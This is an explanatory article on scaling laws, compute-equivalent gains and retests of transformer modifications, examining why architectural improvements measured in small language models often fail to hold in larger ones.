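# Why architectural improvements found in small AI models often fail to hold in large ones

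## How language models are trained, scaled up and compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its architecture determines which operations the network applies to its input, and in what order. Researchers propose far more architectures than they can try in large models, so they first test each new design in a small model against an existing one, called the baseline. Many designs that beat the baseline in a small model show no advantage in a large one, but a few extend their lead as the models grow.

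### Training, loss and compute

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes an error. It then works backwards through the network to find which small change to each of the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, would reduce the error. It makes all those changes and goes on to the next batch of text. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues presented in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

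A language model's error is measured by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. Lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports the loss in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. The vocabulary in that paper had 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

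Users care about what a model can do, so comparing models by loss needs some justification. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. The researchers checked this for two variants of one architecture and found that both followed the same trend when accuracy on several simple tasks was plotted against loss. This relationship does not hold when the training data changes, so a fair comparison of architectures keeps the text fixed and varies only the design.

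Some settings, called hyperparameters, are not learned in training, so researchers have to choose them beforehand. They include the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the batch size, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments), and the ratio of the network's width to its depth. Some matter much more than others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the width-to-depth ratio by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, but a badly chosen learning rate can ruin a run.

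Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass that finds the adjustments costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D tokens, the total compute C is therefore

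C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For Chinchilla this gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues meant Chinchilla to use the same compute as Gopher, an earlier and larger model whose budget they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule of thumb is within a few percent of the intended figure. The rule omits the compute that depends on how long a stretch of text the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this because their networks were wide relative to the length of their texts.

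### The LSTM and the transformer

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the leading architecture for language modelling before the transformer. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed it to fix a fault of earlier recurrent networks, in which the error signal faded as it passed back through a long text. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, in order. After each token it computes a new state, a fixed-length list of numbers, from the previous state and the new token. Anything from earlier in the text that matters later has to fit into that list. Gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step, set how much of the old state remains, how much new input enters and how much passes on to the rest of the network. *Long Short-Term Memory* reports learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Each step takes the same amount of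 computation however long the text is. But each state depends on the previous one, so a processor built for thousands of simultaneous operations cannot work on all positions of a text at once. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that more parallel hardware does not help.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that keeps no running state. At each position, the transformer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query with the keys at all positions to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and forms the weighted sum of the values. This operation, called attention, is written in matrix form as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key vector and softmax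 is the function that produces the weights. A language model adds a mask that sets the weights of later positions to zero, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and many such layers follow one another. Within a layer, no position's output depends on another's, so the hardware can compute them all at once. However, attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. The first transformer was a translation system. On English to German, it beat the best earlier results by more than 2 points of BLEU, the standard translation score, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

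*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised relative of the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute. Findings about the classic LSTM are therefore weak evidence about recurrent networks in general.

### What researchers change

Most architectural research today keeps the transformer and changes one part of it. Such a change is called a modification. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey he updated in April 2026, that models from 2024 and 2025 are still structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. They differ from it in a few parts.

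The activation function sits between the two linear steps of the feed-forward network and keeps them from collapsing into one. The 2017 transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated activation in current models. It multiplies one linear transformation of the input by a smooth gate computed from another. Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range, and designers can change both its formula and its location. Vaswani and colleagues put it after each attention and feed-forward step. The current practice is to put it before them, and according to Lourie and colleagues, the field took nearly three years to settle this apparently minor point.

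Position encoding gives a transformer information about word order, which attention by itself ignores. The original transformer added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to its input, but most recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Linear attention avoids comparing every pair of tokens, so computation grows only in proportion to text length.

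The most drastic of the common changes is the mixture of experts, which replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Inkling 2 Mini, an openly licensed model from November 2026 with 26.4 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.4 billion. The total is a poor guide to the training compute of such a model, so N in 6 × N × D has to count only the parameters each token uses.

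### The scaling law

When researchers train a series of models of one design with more and more compute, the losses fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is the formula they fit to it:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α).

L(C) is the loss at compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the part of the loss that compute can reduce. The factor a sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Subtracting E and using logarithmic scales on both axes turns the curve into a straight line. Changing a moves the line up or down, and α is its steepness.

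The exponents are small, and slight differences between them have large effects. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set E at 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for their own transformers was 0.154, at which halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times the compute. The two studies used much the same architecture but different training text and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Exponents from different studies therefore can't be used to compare two designs, which have to be tested in the same experiment.

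Estimates of E also call for caution, because E is not observed directly. It is the level towards which the fitted curve flattens out, and small models are far from it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs, all on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but gave widely different values of E.

The law also assumes that each compute budget is split optimally between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues started from a version that includes both, L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q, where the second term shrinks as the model size N grows and the third shrinks as the amount of data D grows. If compute is 6ND and the split is optimal, this reduces to the simple law with α = pq/(p + q). Researchers disagreed about the optimal split. Kaplan and colleagues' figures imply that, with ten times more compute, the model should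 be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much data with the same compute, and it performed clearly better.

Later work has supported the finding that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues, notes that other groups had confirmed this result. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the Hoffmann analysis, but also found no trend in the ratio as compute rose.

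### Why tests start small

If D grows in proportion to N, then 6 × N × D grows with the square of N, and a model twice the size takes four times as much compute to train. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Their smallest models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. By the same arithmetic, training Chinchilla, which is no longer a large model, takes as much compute as nearly 5,000 of the billion-parameter runs or close to 300 million of the smallest.

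Hoffmann and colleagues observe that the largest models can typically be trained only once, so developers must settle the design in advance. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step after experiments at various scales. Epoch AI, the research institute that published their article, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs for released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

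Architectural changes are usually tested on small models first and then on larger ones. *PowLU* (2026), for example, compared a new activation function with SwiGLU on a series of small models, fitted scaling laws to the results, and also trained models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters to see whether the function worked at those sizes too. Few proposals reach the second stage, so for most of them, conclusions about models that cost millions of times more have to rest on the small tests alone.

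Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many published modifications in one shared setting and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They changed the code and the tasks rather than increasing model size, so scale is only one of several possible explanations. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a modest loss target and 29 times to reach a lower one. A comparison using only small amounts of compute would have shown a good improvement but missed most of the gain, which is one of the largest on record.

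## What it means for an improvement to hold at larger scale

The LSTM figures of 7.9 and 29 are compute-equivalent gains, which measure how many times as much compute the old design needs to reach the same loss as the new one. Both figures come from the same pair of designs, so the gain has to be described as a function of compute rather than a single number. An improvement holds at larger scale if that function stays clearly above 1 as compute grows.

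### Measuring the gain

The term comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They used training compute as a common unit for comparing techniques that improve finished models, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, because five points on one benchmark may mean much more than five on another.

To measure the gain from a new architecture, researchers train the baseline at several compute budgets and fit a scaling law to the losses. They then train the new design and use the baseline's scaling law to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The gain is that estimate divided by the compute the new design used. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the gain appears as the horizontal distance between the two curves.

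*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) measures its design, NESTOR, by how much compute other designs would need to match its loss. NESTOR is a mixture of experts that also sends each token through only some of the attention parameters. At the largest size tested, an ordinary mixture of experts would have needed 1.22 times NESTOR's compute, and a dense transformer, in which every token uses all the parameters, would have needed 4.1 times.

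Some papers instead give the fraction of compute saved. *SMELT* (2026) defines its efficiency gain as one minus the ratio of the new design's compute to the old one's, so a twofold gain becomes 50%. Large gains look similar as percentages, because a tenfold gain is 90% and a twentyfold gain is 95%.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). If the baseline reaches some loss with compute C, the new design reaches the same loss with C/f(C). An f(C) of 2 means the new design needs half the compute, and an f(C) of 0.5 means it needs twice as much.

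### Why the exponents matter

Suppose both designs follow scaling laws with the same irreducible loss E. The baseline has the factor a and the exponent α, and the new design has a′ and α′. The two losses are equal when

E + a·C^(−α) = E + a′·(C/f)^(−α′).

E cancels, and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1−α/α′).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is the same at every amount of compute. One accurate measurement at any size is then enough to find this scale-independent gain. If α′ is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If α′ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and with enough compute it falls below 1, however large it was initially.

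For a long time, the evidence favoured equal exponents. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that better models lowered the error without changing the exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs and found that one exponent fitted them all, even a hybrid in which an LSTM replaced half the transformer. A slightly worse architecture could therefore match a better one with a fixed multiple of the data, whatever the target loss. Both papers varied data rather than compute, so their results are only indirect evidence about f(C).

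Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found exceptions in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They fitted separate scaling laws to several variants of the transformer, and the gain over the standard design grew with compute for every variant. The best one, which adds layers partway through training, had a gain of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The researchers then trained a model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. The fitted gain at that scale was 1.8, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. This means the gain grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, though the projection extends almost four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

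The derivation also assumes that E is the same for both designs, as it should be in principle, because E is a property of the text. But Chu and colleagues fitted a lower E for NESTOR than for the ordinary mixture of experts, although the two exponents agreed to three digits. If that difference were real, NESTOR would eventually reach losses that the other design could not match with any amount of compute, and the gain would no longer be defined. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because each law has three numbers fitted to only four model sizes. But the results support a steady gain of 1.13 to 1.29 within the range tested, from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters used per token.

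### An invented example

Consider a new design that needs twice the baseline's compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP, but whose gain grows as C^0.2:

f(C) = 0.5 × (C/10¹⁷)^0.2.

The design breaks even when (C/10¹⁷)^0.2 equals 2. This crossover happens at 2⁵, or 32, times the starting compute, which is 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, compute has grown by a factor of 10⁸, so (C/10¹⁷)^0.2 is about 40 and the gain is about 20. A laboratory that tested the design only at 10¹⁷ FLOP would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues say that such designs may exist.

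The exponents behind this turnaround differ only slightly. For the gain to grow as C^0.2, α′ must be 1.25 times α, so if the baseline's exponent is 0.093, the new design's is 0.116. If the new design's exponent were 0.103 instead, the gain would grow as C^0.1, the crossover would move to about 10²⁰ FLOP, and the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 3. An error of 0.013 in an exponent measured on small models is enough to confuse the two cases.

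When a gain changes with compute, its value at C also depends on whether C is the baseline's compute or the new design's. In the original example, the new design needs 20 times less compute to match a baseline trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new design itself is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the baseline needs about 42 times more to match it. Davidson and colleagues define the gain by the new method's compute, and Gundlach and colleagues define it by the baseline's. The two definitions give the same value only when the gain is constant or the two designs perform equally well with the same compute.

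### Converting loss into compute

Experiments measure loss, and a large gain in compute efficiency can produce a small difference in loss. A constant twofold gain multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α). With α = 0.093, this factor is 0.94, a reduction of about 6%.

The reducible loss shrinks as models grow, so the same twofold gain produces an ever smaller gap in loss. The table shows this, with losses in nats, for the law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern transformer. The lower rows are for illustration, because they extend the law far beyond the small models in that study.

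| Baseline's compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Gap from a twofold gain | Extra compute worth 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.26 | 0.14 | 5% |
| 10²¹ | 0.96 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.41 | 0.03 | 31% |

A shrinking gap in loss therefore does not prove that an improvement is fading. In the table, the gap falls by more than four fifths while the gain stays at exactly 2. The invented design, compared with the same baseline law at equal compute, looks clearly worse at 10¹⁷ FLOP, where it trails by 0.19 nats. At 10²⁵ FLOP it leads by only 0.12 nats, but the baseline would need 42 times more compute to catch up.

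The conversion also depends on the fitted law. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, a 6% reduction in reducible loss is worth about 1.5 times the compute, not twice. How the law treats E, the irreducible loss, matters too. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without an irreducible part and got an exponent of 0.050, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists in a survey of published fits. Under their law, a drop in loss from 3.00 to 2.93 is worth 1.6 times the compute, compared with 2 times under the law behind the table. So gains from different papers can be compared only roughly, even when the papers report their losses accurately.

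### Scale, code, tasks and hardware

An improvement that "doesn't hold up" may have failed any of four tests, only one of which concerns scale. In that test, the code, data and measure of success stay fixed while the amount of compute, C, changes, and f(C) describes the result.

Another question is whether the gain can be reproduced in someone else's codebase. Narang and colleagues' 2021 retest of published transformer modifications largely tested this. A gain can disappear in a new codebase even at the model size where it was first found, for instance because the other team's baseline is better tuned, so its absence there isn't evidence about the scaling exponents.

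A gain may also depend on the task or the data. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on examples of people following instructions improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times, but gave no benefit on many other language benchmarks. Fine-tuning is not an architectural change, and they worked from published results rather than their own experiments, but any gain measured on one benchmark may similarly fail to carry over to others. Loss on general text is a broader measure. When Bansal and colleagues repeated their comparison of the transformer and its LSTM hybrid on Chinese to English translation, the two still had the same exponent, which is some reassurance that the result was not specific to one dataset.

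Finally, FLOP counts only partly reflect the hardware and time that training requires. An LSTM that matched a transformer FLOP for FLOP would still train more slowly, because it has to process text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues cite FlashAttention, which computes the same attention faster and with less energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. FLOP counts also leave out memory. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with a mixture of experts that used only 0.85 billion per token, but the hardware had to store all 17.5 billion of its parameters.

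Even the FLOP count depends on which operations researchers include. NESTOR uses no more compute than its baselines if attention is counted in full, but 4–8% more under the common approximation that leaves out the comparisons between tokens. That difference is a large part of NESTOR's advantage over its closest rival, which is as low as a factor of 1.13. Chen and colleagues also measured training time and found that their variants' gains grew with scale on that measure too.

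### The choice of baseline

Gundlach and colleagues constructed a case that seems to break the definition. They imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design but are trained with increasing compute, which grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical trend for notable models. The gain of these models over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays at 2.

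Nobody improves the design at any point in the series. The 63% arises because the LSTM has a lower exponent, 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093, so every increase in compute widens the gap between them. The formula for f(C) gives similar growth from these exponents alone, at 48% a year if C is the LSTM's compute and 73% if it is the transformer's. The definition still holds, because a laboratory deciding what to train next needs to know the gain over the best design it already has, and growth relative to a design it abandoned years ago doesn't measure that.

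The 0% figure is less certain than the argument it illustrates. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixtures of experts, and took the constant gain of 2 from earlier studies. Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained over 300 models and found that the gain over dense transformers rises with compute as a power law. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the pair of models described above supports this prediction. After training on the same trillion tokens, the mixture of experts had a slightly lower loss than the dense model, which had used about seven times the compute. A single pair can confirm the size of the gain but not that it grows with compute. The evidence for that growth comes from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the same company's Ling models, reports an average gain of about 3, also rising with compute.

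Chu and colleagues' results give an outside check on the constant gain of 2. At roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a dense transformer needs 4.1 times as much compute as NESTOR to reach the same loss, and a mixture of experts needs 1.22 times as much, so the mixture of experts has a gain of about 3.4 over the dense model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, cites another estimate, a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and argues that the gain from mixtures of experts depends strongly on scale. The estimates differ widely, but a constant 2 now looks too low. If the gain grows with scale, the imagined series would also show some progress against dense transformers, although probably much less than against LSTMs.

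The baseline also matters for single components. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of four parts of a modern transformer, including its activation function and position encoding, by replacing that part with an older version. Multiplied together, the four gains came to 3.55. When they replaced all four parts at once, the modern design's gain was only 1.33 according to the fitted scaling laws, or 2.7 according to individual training curves. An old part seems to hurt performance more in a modern network than among the parts it was designed to work with. A modification's gain over one transformer therefore doesn't reliably predict its gain over another, even at the same size.

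Published rates of progress often leave out the effect of scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. If many gains depend on scale, such a rate applies only to a particular baseline and path of compute growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests this may also be because developers were scaling up and looking for designs that suited large runs. If compute were limited for a long time, they might instead find designs that make better use of small runs.

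## What happened when published transformer modifications were retested

By 2021, researchers had published dozens of modifications to the transformer, but the most widely used models contained few of them. To find out why, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested the modifications and found that most brought little benefit. Two other groups had already run similar retests on recurrent networks.

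### Earlier retests of recurrent networks

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and note prediction in Bach chorales. They tried 200 random hyperparameter settings for each design on each task, for a total of 5,400 runs. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Seven of the eight removed or simplified a part, so the study is better evidence about which parts of an LSTM matter than about proposed improvements.

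Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer designs that had beaten it in published results, the recurrent highway network and a cell that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. They gave all three designs the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose the hyperparameters for each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small standard dataset, the LSTM reached 58.3, the searched cell 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. Both newer designs did better than in their original publications, so the retest had not handicapped them. The LSTM had improved more because earlier comparisons had used poorly tuned versions of it.

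Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a difference of 1.0 in perplexity was robust. By that standard, the LSTM's lead over the searched cell on Penn Treebank is small but real. On a second dataset, the lead grew to 3.9. The researchers suspected that the cell had been overfitted to Penn Treebank, the dataset the search had used to select it.

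### How the 2021 retest worked

Fedus and colleagues used a baseline with 223 million parameters. Its encoder, which reads the input, and its decoder, which writes the output, had 12 layers each. The baseline already differed from the 2017 transformer by applying normalization before each attention and feed-forward step and by using relative attention, which encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. All the models ran in Mesh TensorFlow, a codebase created by one of the transformer's inventors.

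The main results cover 51 variants. Some changed only the activation function, the normalization or the number of layers. Others shared parameters between layers, changed how the model computes its output probabilities, or replaced attention altogether. Each model first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned it on language-understanding tests (SuperGLUE), news summaries (XSum) and factual questions answered from memory (WebQuestions). They also trained each design from scratch to translate English into German.

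For a fair comparison, the study kept either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's, but often not both. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the encoder, had as many parameters as the baseline but needed only about a sixth of the operations. Its higher loss therefore doesn't show that it uses compute less efficiently. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, had far fewer parameters but needed 3.6 times the operations. The study doesn't report compute-equivalent gains, which would put such designs on a common scale.

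The researchers used the same hyperparameters for nearly all variants. To measure random variation, they trained each variant five times for the first eighth of the full training length. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.005 nats for the baseline and similar for most of the better variants. The losses at the end of training have no such error estimate, so differences of about 0.01 nats in final loss mean little.

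### Which changes helped

At the end of pretraining, 15 of the 51 variants had a lower loss than the baseline, but only eight beat it by more than 0.02 nats. Five of them used gated activation functions, including SwiGLU and GeGLU. The other three were a mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts that sends each token to only one expert) and product key memory, which looks up a few entries in a large learned table. These three had between 1.9 and 4.9 times the baseline's parameters, although each token used only some of them.

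The table shows selected results. A positive lead means a lower loss than the baseline's. BLEU is a translation score, and higher is better.

| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Operations relative to baseline | Lead after one eighth of training (nats) | Lead at the end (nats) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 26.62 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 1.0 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 27.02 |
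| RMSNorm | 223 | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 1.05 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 26.94 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 1.05 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 26.81 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 1.5 | −0.045 | 0.017 | 26.82 |
| Transparent attention | 223 | 1.0 | 0.001 | −0.036 | 26.80 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 0.9 | −0.038 | −0.025 | 26.58 |
| Funnel Transformer | 223 | 0.2 | −0.106 | −0.080 | 23.20 |
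| Universal Transformer | 84 | 3.6 | −0.224 | −0.215 | 23.91 |

RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, improved results slightly and made training about 5% faster. The mixture of softmaxes, which blends several output distributions, also lowered the final loss, but it ran 36% fewer training steps per second. Sharing parameters across layers generally hurt performance. The Evolved Transformer, found by another automated search, did slightly worse than the original transformer.

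Some results depended on the task. Transparent attention, which adds connections between the encoder's layers, was proposed for translation. In the retest, it was still slightly better than the baseline at translation but scored only 54 on SuperGLUE, compared with the baseline's 72. SuperGLUE scores are a rough guide, though. A variant with the GeLU activation function finished pretraining with the same loss as the baseline but scored four points higher on SuperGLUE. SwiGLU's gain on SuperGLUE was about as large, so its lower loss may not explain its higher score.

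The researchers also repeated the experiments with a baseline that learned a separate vector for each position instead of using relative attention. The same kinds of change helped, but by different amounts. The mixture of experts' lead fell from 0.053 to 0.019 nats, while SwiGLU's rose from 0.049 to 0.059. The codebase, training data and baseline size were essentially the same, so changing one component removed most of the mixture of experts' advantage.

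### The role of the codebase

Fedus and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful changes had at least one of three traits. They were minor, such as a new activation function, they added parameters or slowed the model down, or they were first developed in Mesh TensorFlow. The last group included the mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and the Synthesizer, which replaces or supplements attention scores with patterns computed in other ways. The researchers suspected that improvements depend heavily on implementation details.

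The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer also had many more parameters, which could explain their success in any codebase. Only two of the seven Synthesizer variants had a lower final loss than the baseline, each by just 0.010 nats, and both kept ordinary attention alongside the new patterns. Several inventors of successful modifications also helped run the retest, including Noam Shazeer, who had proposed SwiGLU and GeGLU. Their designs may have done well because the inventors knew how to implement them, or because they had already compared them with a similar, strong baseline. Testing the modifications in a second codebase would have helped separate these explanations, but the study used only one.

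The researchers considered four other reasons why so many modifications might have failed:

- **An unusual codebase.** They thought this unlikely because other teams had achieved leading results with it. Their code also came within 0.3 BLEU of the original transformer's published translation score.
- **Unsuitable tasks.** They argued that their tests covered most common uses of the transformer in language processing.
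- **A lack of tuning.** They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two improved on the first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.
- **Mistakes in the code.** They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

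These checks make it unlikely that the experiment failed as a whole, but individual results could still be wrong. The tuning test covered only one design, and most of the implementations had no outside confirmation. The researchers concluded that modifications often don't transfer to new code and new tasks, which is plausible mainly because the other explanations look weaker. They also pointed out that modifications that transferred easily would probably have been adopted more widely.

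"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" recommended testing new modifications in several unrelated codebases and on a wide range of tasks, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs. It also recommended keeping hyperparameters fixed as far as possible, on the grounds that a useful improvement shouldn't need special settings. Greff and colleagues instead tuned every variant separately, because different designs may need different settings. Keeping hyperparameters fixed shows whether a change works as a direct replacement in an existing model, but not how good the new design would be with settings of its own.

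### Why this was not a test of scale

The 2021 study didn't train the same designs at increasing sizes, so it didn't test whether gains disappear as models get larger, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. Its baseline had 223 million parameters throughout, and the variants with more parameters were different designs. When a published gain didn't reappear, the cause could have been the code, data, task, tuning, model size or chance in the original experiment.

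So a modification that fails in a large model might also have failed in a small one trained with the same code and data. The study can't show whether SwiGLU's advantage would hold at 100 billion parameters, or whether one of the designs that did worse than the baseline would beat it at that size.

The losses at two points in training provide limited evidence about the effect of compute. Between those points, compute grew eightfold while each model's size stayed fixed. The leads of the mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer grew, while SwiGLU's shrank slightly. The mixture of softmaxes went from clearly behind to slightly ahead. A short run would therefore have ranked some of these designs differently. But scaling up normally increases model size as well as data, so we can infer little about the designs' scaling exponents from these changes.

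### A retest of newer modifications

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar study at Tencent with mostly newer modifications. Their main model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 23 billion tokens. They report 20 modifications, but this count includes the baseline, so there were 19. They held the training recipe fixed and judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. This average had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across three runs of the baseline.

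Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. The biggest gain, only 0.9 points, came from Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero. After correcting for the number of tests, Zhao and colleagues counted two real improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, which changes where normalization takes place.

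Even a count of two may be too high. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the random variation, and the correction treats that estimate as exact. A direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, above the 0.0026 threshold that testing 19 modifications would require. HybridNorm had only one run at this size, and its training broke down at 3 billion parameters.

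Seven other promising modifications, including Softpick, stayed ahead of the baseline at 3 billion parameters, but Softpick fell from first to sixth among them. All seven comparisons used the same run of the larger baseline, so if that run happened to be poor, all seven modifications would look better than they are.

The largest failure was sigmoid attention, which computes each attention weight separately, so the weights no longer have to add up to one. Its loss was 0.058 nats higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. The exact size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the paper's description of the individual benchmarks accounts for at most 11 points. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. The researchers suggest that the model could no longer focus its attention on one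 particular earlier word. A change to attention can apparently damage such a skill with a much smaller effect on the average loss, so comparing models by loss alone can understate the damage.

The codebase limited this study too. HyperConnections, a design with several parallel streams of information between layers, scored two points below the baseline, but Zhao and colleagues implemented only part of it because their shared code couldn't access some of the inputs the full design needs. The result is weak evidence against the published version, whose inventors also reported their gains on a much larger model. The hardware seems to have mattered less. When the researchers retrained the baseline on different processors with the same code, its average accuracy changed by 0.01 points. Its score on one benchmark moved by 2.9 points, however, so an improvement of two or three points on a single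 benchmark could easily be noise.

### The modifications that became standard

Zhao and colleagues describe their baseline as the community standard for open models. It combines SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and grouped-query attention. The 2021 study had found both SwiGLU and RMSNorm helpful, and their wide adoption is consistent with that finding. The choice between SwiGLU and GeGLU seems unimportant. Their losses differed by only 0.003 nats in 2021, and replacing one with the other in the 2026 study changed average accuracy by about 0.05 points. RMSNorm has become so common that *Peri-LN* (2025), which compares normalization placements in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, uses it in most experiments.

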